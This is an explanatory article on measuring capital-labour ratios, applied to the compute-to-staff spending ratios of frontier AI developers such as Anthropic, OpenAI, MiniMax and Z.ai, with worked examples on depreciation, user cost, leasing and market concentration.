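# The compute-to-staff ratio of frontier AI developers and what it implies for concentration and oversight

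## What is a capital-labour ratio, and how do economists measure it?

The capital-labour ratio is the amount of capital a firm, industry or country uses in production, divided by the amount of labour it uses. Capital here means long-lived things used to make other things, such as machines, buildings, land and software, but not shares or bank balances. An oil refinery has a much higher ratio than a hairdressing salon. The labour-capital ratio is the inverse.

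Companies that build the most capable AI models spend more on computing power than on employees, and the capital-labour ratio can describe them if computing power is counted as the capital. The same measurement problems apply. A machine bought this year will still be in use in five years, machines and working hours are measured in different units, and a firm that owns its equipment receives no bill for using it.

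### Capital as a stock

Adding up the price of everything a firm has ever bought gives too high a figure, since some of it has worn out or gone for scrap. Most statistical offices correct for this with the perpetual inventory method, which the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statisticians, sets out in detail. In its simplest form, with a constant yearly rate of depreciation δ, the stock K at the end of year t is

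K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t − 1) + I(t)

where I is the year's investment, in constant prices. Suppose a new firm buys machines for $100 million, $60 million and $80 million in three successive years, and that machines lose 20% of their value each year. After the first year its stock is $100 million. In the second year $80 million of that remains, and the new machines bring the total to $140 million. In the third year $112 million remains and the total comes to $192 million, against the $240 million that the firm has spent.

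Small differences in convention change these figures. The OECD's version of the formula deducts half a year's depreciation from purchases in the year they arrive, which gives $90 million, $126 million and $173 million on the same numbers. The depreciation rate is also often an estimate. A common rule divides a number around 2 by the average service life, so a machine loses 20% a year if it lasts ten years and 10% if it lasts twenty. Where investment records do not go back far enough, the manual suggests estimating the opening stock by dividing the first recorded year's investment by the sum of the depreciation rate and the long-run growth rate of investment. A firm that invests $100 million in that year, with 20% depreciation and 5% growth, would start at $400 million.

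Economists can also measure machines by what they are worth or by what they can do. A delivery van in its last year carries as many parcels as before but would sell for very little. Statisticians therefore calculate a wealth stock for balance sheets and a separate productive stock for studying production. In the OECD's worked example, the same sixteen years of purchases amount to 4,112 currency units as wealth stock and 5,502 as productive stock, about a third more.

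The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in the *Office of Productivity and Technology* chapter of its methods handbook, assumes that assets lose capacity slowly at first and quickly near the end of their lives. Under the bureau's assumptions for equipment, a machine with a ten-year life keeps 67% of its capacity after five years, compared with 33% if it lost a constant 20% of its remaining capacity each year. Part of the gap arises because the constant rate also has to cover machines that firms scrap early, which the bureau accounts for separately. The rest comes from different assumptions about how assets lose efficiency, on which solid evidence is scarce, according to the OECD manual.

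### What a year's use of capital costs

A stock of machines is an amount on a given day, while a wage bill is a flow over a year, so putting them in one ratio takes some care. To compare capital with pay, economists calculate the user cost of capital, which is what a year's use of an asset costs. They don't need this step for labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that capital services usually can't be measured directly because companies own most of the assets they use.

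The reasoning starts from an owner who rents the machine out. If the rent covered only depreciation, the owner would lose money every year, since the sum tied up in the machine could have earned a return elsewhere. The rent must also make up for any fall in the price of such machines. This gives

c = p × (r + δ − i)

where p is the price of a new asset, r the rate of return after general inflation, δ the depreciation rate, and i the change that the owner expects in the price of such assets, again after inflation. A $1 million machine with an 8% return, 20% depreciation and a steady price costs $280,000 a year. If new machines of its kind are getting 10% cheaper every year, i is −10% and the cost rises to $380,000. Depreciation alone, at $200,000, would capture little more than half of that. The manual allows statisticians to leave out the price term when an asset's price moves roughly with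 prices in general, and warns of bias when it does not. National statistics keep computers in a class of their own partly because their prices behave so differently from those of other equipment.

### Labour in heads, hours or pay

The crudest measure of labour is the number of employees, which gives a part-time cleaner and a full-time surgeon the same weight. Counting hours worked accounts for part-time work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the hours of employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers, and leaves out paid holidays. It also publishes a measure called labour input, which weights the hours of different groups by their share of total pay, so that a shift towards experienced or educated workers counts as more labour. In the US private nonfarm business sector in 2025, hours rose 0.4% and labour input rose 1.1%, according to the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity*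 (2026).

The third way to measure labour is by the total cost of employing people, including benefits and any shares they receive. An advantage of this measure is that it is in dollars, like the user cost of capital. Its weakness is that a general rise in salaries looks like an increase in labour even if headcount and hours stay the same.

### Four measures that people confuse

"Capital-intensive" can refer to several measures. Capital per worker, or per hour, is the capital stock or its services divided by the quantity of labour. The ratio of capital cost to labour cost is a year's user cost of capital divided by a year's pay. Capital's share of income is the fraction of value added (sales minus bought-in materials and services) that goes to capital. Capital per unit of output is the capital stock divided by value added.

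A hypothetical bottling plant and research laboratory each have 100 employees. Both have equipment that lasts about twenty years and depreciates by 10% a year. Adding a 5% return makes the yearly user cost 15% of the capital stock. Neither earns any profit beyond that return.

| | Bottling plant | Research laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Total pay | $5 million | $30 million |
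| Capital stock | $20 million | $40 million |
| Yearly user cost of capital | $3 million | $6 million |
| Capital per worker | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Capital cost divided by labour cost | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Capital's share of income | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Capital per dollar of yearly output | $2.50 | $1.11 |

The laboratory is twice as capital-intensive as the bottling plant when measured by capital per worker, but a third as capital-intensive when measured by the cost ratio, because its scientists earn so much. If the laboratory's instruments lasted four years instead of twenty, depreciation would rise to 50%, the yearly user cost to $22 million and the cost ratio to 0.73, which is above the plant's. Capital per worker would not change. Anyone comparing firms with highly paid staff and short-lived equipment therefore has to say which measure they are using.

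The cost ratio and capital's share of income can each be calculated from the other as long as all income goes either to labour or to the cost of capital. If the cost ratio is x, capital's share is x/(1 + x), so a ratio of 3 corresponds to a share of 75%. This formula no longer holds when there is profit above the cost of capital.

### Why official capital income includes profit

Wages are recorded when they are paid, but the payment an owner notionally makes for using its own machines leaves no record. Statistical agencies therefore usually subtract pay and certain taxes from value added and treat the remainder as the income of capital. Most of this remainder is called gross operating surplus in the national accounts.

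Statisticians then commonly choose the rate of return in the user-cost formula so that the total cost of capital services equals the remainder. The OECD manual gives the conditions under which this is valid, including full competition, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and a complete list of the firm's assets. The method counts any extra profit from market power, and any earnings from unmeasured assets such as a brand or an efficient organisation, as a return on machines.

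If the bottling plant raised its prices and its value added rose from $8 million to $10 million, with the same workers and machines, capital income calculated by subtraction would rise from $3 million to $5 million. Capital's share would rise from 37.5% to 50%, although the plant would be using no more capital. The method can also understate the cost of capital. When the surplus is negative, the method implies a negative cost for some assets, which makes no sense for a loss-making firm that uses a lot of expensive equipment.

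The alternative is to take a rate of return from financial markets and record any profit as a separate item. This avoids assuming perfect competition, but economists have to choose the rate with little guidance from theory. The choice often makes only a modest difference to growth rates. According to the manual, estimates of the level of capital are much more sensitive to choices of method. This sensitivity affects comparisons between two firms in a single year, because those are comparisons of levels.

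### What the ratio is for

Economists use the ratio to compare industries and to explain why output per hour grows. The usual framework comes from a 1957 article by Robert Solow. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' version, growth in output per hour is approximately the growth of total factor productivity (output growth that measured inputs do not account for), plus the growth of capital per hour multiplied by capital's share, plus a similar term for changes in the make-up of the workforce. In 2025, capital per hour in the US private nonfarm business sector rose 2.3% and output per hour rose 2.2%. The bureau attributes 0.9 percentage points of the rise in output per hour to capital, 0.4 to the make-up of the workforce and 0.8 to total factor productivity, which do not sum to 2.2 because of rounding. These figures imply a capital share of roughly two-fifths, which includes profit because the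 bureau calculates it by the subtraction method.

Over a year or two, the ratio can change for reasons that have little to do with technology, because firms can cut hours much faster than they can get rid of machines. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Business Sector* series, capital per hour added 4.3 points to productivity growth in 2020, when the pandemic sent workers home, and subtracted 1.2 points in 2021, when they came back. Over longer periods, relative prices matter more. The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes* explain that when wages rise faster than the price of capital, firms tend to replace labour with capital, which raises the ratio.

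Size does not enter into it: a chain of a thousand launderettes has about the same ratio as a single launderette.

### The terms for AI companies

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to operate them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on slowing AI development, describes compute as the main input of a leading AI company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that the word can also mean a number of calculations or the chips alone.

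To train a model, a developer feeds it very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its internal parameters until its outputs improve. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and later stages refine the result. Inference means running a model after training, such as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. It has required more computing power since developers began building models that work through intermediate steps before answering. Inference includes use by the company's own researchers as well as by customers.

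Economists have already begun to treat compute like other capital. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats compute as a stock that grows with investment and shrinks with depreciation, much as in the three-year example above. Unlike the machines in a bottling plant, all the chips already installed produce more useful output when software improves, whereas a better chip design affects only new purchases. Developers also rent much of their compute from other companies, which makes it less obvious that compute should count as capital.

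The compute-to-staff ratio, a version of the cost ratio in the table, is a developer's yearly cost of compute divided by its yearly cost of staff, including pay in shares. Compute per head, in dollars or in chips, corresponds to capital per worker. The two measures can rank companies differently for the same reasons that the plant and the laboratory swapped ranks.

A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Lawmakers need a definition that is easier to check. *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a frontier developer, and one whose yearly revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a large frontier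 developer. Because the legal threshold stays fixed while the ordinary meaning shifts as models improve, the law requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales or capacity. The four-firm share is the combined percentage share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, so it ranges from near zero for a market of many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market, for which the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. US competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above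 that.

If one of four firms had 70% of the market and the others 10% each, the four-firm share would be 100%, as in the department's example, but the index would be 5,200, twice as high. An older edition of the US merger guidelines, in its section *1.5 Concentration and Market Shares*, favours the index because it gives more weight to the largest firms and includes those outside the top four. Both measures depend on how the analyst defines the market and what the analyst counts. A company's share of AI sales can differ a good deal from its share of the chips.

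## Does compute count as capital when most of it is rented?

A developer that buys a chip records an asset and writes off its cost over several years. If it rents the same chip from a cloud company, it records a running expense, and the cloud company records the asset. Two developers with the same staff and chips can therefore report very different amounts of capital.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, normally rent their compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that other companies own virtually all of it. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI typically use their parent companies' compute instead.

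### Anthropic's accounts

The clearest case is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the filing that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Later accounts support the compute figure. Sacra's investment research page, *Anthropic*, gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months and $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. Anthropic therefore recorded about $18 of compute expense for each dollar of capital expenditure.

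Anthropic had also promised to pay for far more compute than it was using. By 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. Over the same period, its fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion. An amendment of 2 November put all its purchase commitments and leases, including those signed since September, at about $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due by 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

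Other totals in the press cover different sets of contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) counted $542 billion to $567 billion from the October filing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) added up seven supply contracts to reach $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that by value. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion as they deliver capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. Such commitments resemble sunk costs, which matter for competition.

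A commitment is still a poor measure of capital. Dividing the committed $900.9 billion by Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees gives $170 million each, but suppliers have yet to build much of the equipment, and some of the money will pay for fuel and operation over two decades. US accounting rules partly reflect this distinction. When a lease of more than a year begins, the customer records a right to use the asset and a matching debt. The customer records neither for a cloud service contract, unless the contract gives it control of particular machines.

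### The move towards leasing chips directly

Anthropic's cloud suppliers also compete with it, and the company warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first. It has begun to lease chips itself under a programme called Anthropic Direct, placing them in dedicated data centres that partners build and run. Forlini put the payments under these five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest.

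Tully described this as buying the chips in some cases. The passage Global Data Center Hub quotes from the filing refers to leasing them, which better fits the small sum spent on equipment so far. However, Anthropic expects a growing share of its compute spending to be capital expenditure and other commitments, including leases. It secures buildings early and postpones the larger decision about which chips to put in them.

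In a lease of this kind, the chips may belong to a company created for the deal rather than to the developer or a cloud company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such lease for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to the new company, AI XPV Platform, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it covers remaining losses on the $30 billion up to a limit.

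Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres, which they own and lease to Fluidstack, an operator that serves Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent.

Some of Anthropic's rent can become debt. Broadcom's notes can finance up to $42 billion of chip rent, at 9% interest that compounds rather than being payable in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This is economically close to buying equipment on credit, even though Anthropic does not own the equipment.

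### One developer measured four ways

Anthropic's figures allow a comparison of four measures. The dates do not match exactly, so the results are useful only to about one significant digit.

Owned equipment per employee is the most literal measure of capital per worker. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Dividing the $482 million of first-half purchases by that number gives about $91,000 per employee. This is less than half the $200,000 per worker of the hypothetical bottling plant, though including what remains of earlier purchases would raise the figure.

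The compute-to-staff ratio gives a very different result, 2.8 compared with 0.6 for the bottling plant. It is the $8.9 billion compute expense divided by personnel expenses, which EconoTimes reports as $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026. That is nearly $600,000 per employee for six months, so it almost certainly includes pay in shares. Using capital expenditure instead of compute expense would give a ratio of 0.15.

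Measuring compute in chips rather than dollars avoids the effect of prices. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. That is about 225 per employee, with a range of 160 to 325. The chip estimate is nine months older than the headcount, and because Anthropic has been growing, the true ratio on either date was probably higher.

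The fourth measure adds the capital and workers of suppliers. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method, in which a product's total capital requirement includes the equipment of the firms that make it, of their suppliers, of those suppliers' suppliers and so on. Suppose that matrix A lists what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of output, and that k lists the capital each industry uses per dollar of output. The total capital behind a dollar of final sales is then

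k(I − A)⁻¹ = k + kA + kA² + …

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the seller's own capital, the second its direct suppliers' capital, and each later term goes one step further back. If a developer uses $0.05 of its own equipment per dollar of sales, and buys $0.50 of cloud services from a company with $3 of equipment per dollar of sales, the first two terms come to $0.05 + $0.50 × 3 = $1.55. Replacing capital with labour in k gives total labour. Leontief used the method in 1953 to compare American exports with goods that competed with imports, and found to general surprise that the exports used less capital per worker.

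No input-output table covers a single AI developer, but the financing deals give enough information to estimate the second term. The TPU racks cost at most about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, and the debt on the buildings is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's central estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.38 gigawatts, which at those rates would represent about $62 billion of suppliers' capital. The older chips in the fleet probably cost less than new TPUs, which would lower the total, but the debt figure excludes any money the building owners put in themselves, which would raise it.

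The number of suppliers' workers is a guess. If there is one supplier worker for every five Anthropic employees, the capital comes to $9.8 million per worker, and if there is one for each employee, it comes to $5.9 million.

| Basis | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owned equipment per employee | $482 million ÷ 5,300 | about $91,000 |
| Compute cost over staff cost | $8.9 billion ÷ $3.15 billion | 2.8 |
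| H100-equivalents per employee | 1.19 million ÷ 5,300 | about 225 |
| Capital per worker, including suppliers | $62 billion ÷ 6,360 to 10,600 workers | $5.9 million to $9.8 million |

The first and last rows use the same unit and differ by a factor of roughly 60 to 110. No plausible correction to the dates or prices would close that gap.

Price changes also make the second and third rows differ. Anthropic's compute expense rose by about three-quarters between the second and third quarters of 2026. The third-quarter expense included $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Part of the increase therefore reflected higher prices, which would raise the cost ratio without adding computing power.

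Ownership also affects the ratio of compute spending to staff costs. Epoch AI thinks that Google DeepMind's compute costs less than half as much per H100-equivalent as rented Nvidia chips, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. If DeepMind and a developer that rents had the same staff costs and computing power, DeepMind's ratio would be less than half the other developer's.

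### How quickly chips lose value

Measuring either the suppliers' capital or the yearly cost of chips that a developer owns requires estimating how long chips last, and companies disagree about that. From January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI. In the same month, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Later that year, the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were understating depreciation because Nvidia's product cycle was only two to three years.

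The assumed life of the racks has a large effect on yearly cost. With a 6% return on the purchase price and straight-line depreciation, the user cost of $34.5 billion of racks is $7.8 billion a year if they last six years, $9.0 billion if they last five and $13.6 billion if they last three. For the same staff, a developer's compute-to-staff ratio would be about 74% higher under the three-year assumption than under the six-year one.

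A chip's useful life can be longer than its product cycle, however, because the chip keeps its value for as long as someone will pay to use it, even if a better one is on sale. Rental prices are a rough guide to that value. According to Epoch AI, renting one H100 on a one-year term cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. By August 2025 the price was $1.30, but on a three-year contract, so part of the later drop reflects the longer term. Those are steep falls for equipment with an assumed life of five or six years. Yet Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in 2026 suggest that the price of using a chip can stop falling or rise when capacity is scarce, and a depreciation schedule set in advance can't capture both periods.

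Chips and related equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, but the building and power supply last much longer. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20. Global Data Center Hub points out that the power contracts will outlast several generations of chips. A single depreciation rate for "compute" therefore depends on how much of the building and power plant the analyst includes.

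### Trained models as assets

A deeper problem with the ratio would remain even if developers owned all their chips. The compute and salaries that go into training a model are partly investment, because the model can earn money long after training ends.

Company accounts mostly don't count research and development (R&D) as capital, because US rules generally require firms to record it as an expense in the year they do it. Under the System of National Accounts, however, which is the international standard for measuring economies, software is a fixed asset if a producer uses it for more than a year, and R&D has counted as investment since the 2008 edition. The 2025 edition classes AI systems as a type of computer software, to be shown as a separate item, and also recognises data as a produced asset. When a firm makes software or does research for its own use and there is no market price, statisticians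 value the result by adding up the costs, including pay, bought-in services and the use of equipment.

In the national accounts, rented chips are the capital of whoever owns them. The rent a developer pays for a training run buys a service, but it then counts toward the value of the model, which is the developer's own capital. Researchers' pay counts toward the model's value in the same way.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to R&D. If about $5.9 billion of that compute went into lasting assets, and we assume that half of staff costs did too, Anthropic invested roughly $7.5 billion in models and research in six months. That is more than 15 times its recorded capital expenditure. Counting only the spending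 left in current production, the compute-to-staff ratio would be about 1.9 instead of 2.8.

It is debatable how much of this spending creates a lasting asset. Developers often replace their leading models within a year, so many individual models would fail the rule that an asset must be used for more than a year. But the data, code and experimental results behind one model help to build the next, and failed experiments are part of the cost of successful ones. Statisticians already accept this reasoning for pharmaceutical research. It supports treating R&D as a continuing stock of knowledge that depreciates fairly quickly, which makes it less important when a developer withdraws a particular model.

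### Accounts that cover only part of a developer

OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 staff in 2025, who cost £258 million, an average of more than £2.3 million each. That is far too high to be salaries alone, and presumably includes large share awards. Multiplying this average by OpenAI's worldwide headcount would assume that employees everywhere have the same mix of jobs and the same share awards as the staff of a small British office.

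The subsidiary's accounts are even less suited to calculating a compute-to-staff ratio. Parent companies usually sign the large supply contracts, so a subsidiary can employ researchers who use enormous amounts of compute without recording the cost, which would put its ratio close to zero. AI XPV Platform has the opposite problem, with billions of dollars of racks and presumably few or no employees.

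A parent company's group accounts do not always solve this. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.76 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, a line that mainly covers shared AI research. Epoch AI notes that it also includes philanthropic, legal and personnel costs, and may leave out research closely tied to products. Because the line combines compute with pay, neither the compute figure nor the staff figure in Google DeepMind's ratio can be calculated from it.

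A reader has to combine filings from several companies to account for Anthropic's leased chips. Accounting rules determine whose balance sheet includes the company that owns the racks, and separate rules determine what each of the others must disclose. According to *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by capefearadvisors, Broadcom correctly reports its guarantee, Apollo its lending and Anthropic its lease. Adding up their figures carelessly could count the same racks more than once.

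### Whether to treat the rent as capital cost

The main reason to treat rented compute as capital is that it does the same work as owned compute. Economists have to estimate the user cost of machines a firm owns, but for rented machines they can use the actual bill. The case is stronger when contracts are long and non-cancellable. A five-year lease covers most of the life of chips that last five or six years, and both company accountants and national statisticians treat such leases much like purchases on credit.

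One argument against counting rented compute as the developer's capital is that the rent covers more than hardware. A cloud bill also includes electricity, maintenance, the cloud company's staff and its profit. Electricity is probably a small part. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 1.38 gigawatts all year would cost about $725 million, or 4% of Anthropic's annualized first-half compute expense. The supplier's profit margin can be much larger. A second argument is that a developer renting by the month can return the chips if demand falls, leaving the owner with the loss. For such short rentals, national statisticians count the asset as the owner's, so counting it again as the developer's would overstate the industry's total capital.

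These objections apply mainly to the capital stock. They are good reasons not to count a cloud company's chips as a developer's assets, but the yearly rent is still mostly a payment for the use of capital. The rent belongs in the compute-to-staff ratio, as long as comparisons with developers that own their chips allow for the cloud company's margin.

The ratio of yearly costs shows how a developer divides its budget between computing power and people. H100-equivalents per employee is a better measure of how much computing power each person has to work with or watch over, ideally with R&D and inference compute counted separately. The suppliers' capital, whoever owns it, is the right measure of how much investment the industry needs. Owned equipment per employee is a poor guide to how developers make AI, but a useful starting point for a creditor who wants to know what Anthropic could sell.

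## How much do frontier developers spend on compute for each dollar spent on staff?

Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent between about $2.70 and $5.80 on compute for each dollar of staff cost in 2025 and 2026. They are the only developers that publish enough to calculate the ratio. OpenAI's accounts allow a rough estimate. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI belong to larger companies that do not report the laboratories' compute and staff costs.

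### The accounts

MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts before they sold shares to the public in January 2026, and Epoch AI used those accounts to break down each company's spending. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $180 million on compute ($142 million for R&D and $38 million for inference) and $48 million on staff, or $3.75 on compute for each dollar spent on staff. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $192 million on compute ($183 million for R&D and $9 million for inference) and $72 million on staff, a ratio of about 2.7. Both companies are much smaller than Anthropic, which by mid-2026 was spending as much on compute every two days as MiniMax had in nine months.

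For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI had to rely on figures obtained by the technology publication The Information. A projected loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion implied costs of $9.7 billion. Training accounted for $4.1 billion, and a gross margin of 40% implied another $2.7 billion for running models for customers. That left $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, so the ratio of compute to staff spending was at least 6.8 ÷ 2.9 = 2.3.

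Anthropic's prospectus has since confirmed that Epoch AI's compute estimate was about right. Sacra puts compute spending at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, including about $2.0 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's total for the year would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which is a plausible increase.

The prospectus also lists personnel costs separately, so a proper compute-to-staff ratio can be calculated. Compute and infrastructure cost $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). EconoTimes' article on headcount reports that personnel costs rose 486% over the same period to $3.15 billion, which implies they were about $540 million in the first half of 2025. The ratio therefore fell from 4.3 to 2.8.

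In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5.80 on compute for each dollar spent on staff. Staff cost $1.7 billion, or $107,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Compute cost $9.9 billion, which *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts at 58% of revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, staff cost $4.8 billion, according to *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the amended prospectus. Compute cost $18.8 billion in the same period, or about $3.90 for each dollar spent on staff.

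OpenAI's ratio is harder to calculate because its accounts group costs by purpose and don't list staff costs separately. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from the company's audited statements. OpenAI spent $34.0 billion in 2025: $19.2 billion on R&D, $7.5 billion on serving customers, $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.6 billion on administration. It paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $17.2 billion, including $10.6 billion for R&D and $6.0 billion for serving customers.

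OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion and spent $16.8 billion on everything else. Its ratio would be about 1 if the first sum was all for compute and the second was all for staff, but much of the second must have gone on advertising, offices, other suppliers' compute and so on. At the three developers with separate figures, staff made up between 31% and 60% of costs other than compute. The same shares would put OpenAI's staff costs between $5.2 billion and $10.1 billion, and its ratio between 1.7 and 3.3. Including compute from other suppliers would raise that range. But OpenAI shares some of its revenue with Microsoft, and if the $17.2 billion includes any of that money, the true ratio is lower.

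| Developer and period | Compute | Staff | Ratio | What the figures include | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $180 million | $48 million | 3.8 | R&D and inference compute; staff with share awards | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $192 million | $72 million | 2.7 | As for MiniMax | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $17.2 billion | At most $16.8 billion | About 1 or more | All payments to Microsoft; all other costs | Zitron |
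| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At least 2.3 | Estimated compute; all other costs | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | $2.33 billion | $0.54 billion | 4.3 | Compute and infrastructure; personnel with share awards | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | $3.15 billion | 2.8 | As above | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $9.86 billion | $1.7 billion | 5.8 | As above | Sacra, Kabir |
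| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | $4.8 billion | 3.9 | As above | Sacra, 凤凰网 |

### Why the figures are not strictly comparable

Counting other costs as staff costs changes the ratio the most. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its operating costs were $34.5 billion. Compute made up 55% of that, leaving $15.7 billion. Treating all of this remainder as staff costs would give a ratio of 1.2, less than a third of the true 3.9. The same mistake would reduce MiniMax's ratio from 3.8 to 1.3 and Z.ai's from 2.7 to 1.6. The 2025 estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore lower limits, and OpenAI's low figure is not evidence that it relies less on compute than the others.

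Pay in shares affects the ratio nearly as much. Of Anthropic's $1.7 billion of staff costs in the third quarter of 2026, $1.1 billion was share awards, according to 凤凰网, and the rest was salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Without the awards, the ratio would be about 16 instead of 5.8. The awards belong in staff costs because employees accept shares in place of salary and existing shareholders bear the cost. But the accounting cost of an award depends on what the company's shares are worth when it makes the award. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, so an award to an engineer who joined in 2026 would add far more to staff costs than the same number of shares awarded to one who joined a year earlier.

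One-off charges can also distort a single quarter. The amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, lists $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme in which Anthropic matches donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a programme for employees' donations. The personnel figure doesn't appear to include these charges. If matching employees' donations were counted as pay, staff costs for the quarter would more than double to $3.7 billion and the ratio would fall from 5.8 to 2.7.

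Developers also use their own models, which can lead to double counting. Neely (2026) reports in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly personnel costs excluding share awards for the first time in April 2026. Neely notes that this value is notional because Anthropic does not pay itself retail prices. The cost of the chips that run Claude for employees is presumably already included in compute spending, so adding the notional value would count it again at a markup.

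Finally, the figures cover different periods. Costs at these companies can double within a few months, so a nine-month figure for one developer may describe a different stage of growth from a six-month figure for another. The share of compute spent on R&D also differs. Z.ai spent 95% of its compute budget on R&D because it had hardly any customers to serve, and its revenue for the half-year was $27 million. MiniMax spent 79% on R&D. Anthropic spent about 60% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. The ratio of R&D compute to all staff costs was 3.0 at MiniMax and 2.5 at Z.ai.

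### Is the ratio rising?

The best-known earlier estimate covers individual models rather than whole companies. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of developing four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, counted compute for experiments as well as the final training run, and included share awards in staff costs. Research staff made up between 29% and 49% of the total, and hardware and energy the rest, which gives a compute-to-staff ratio between 1.0 and 2.4.

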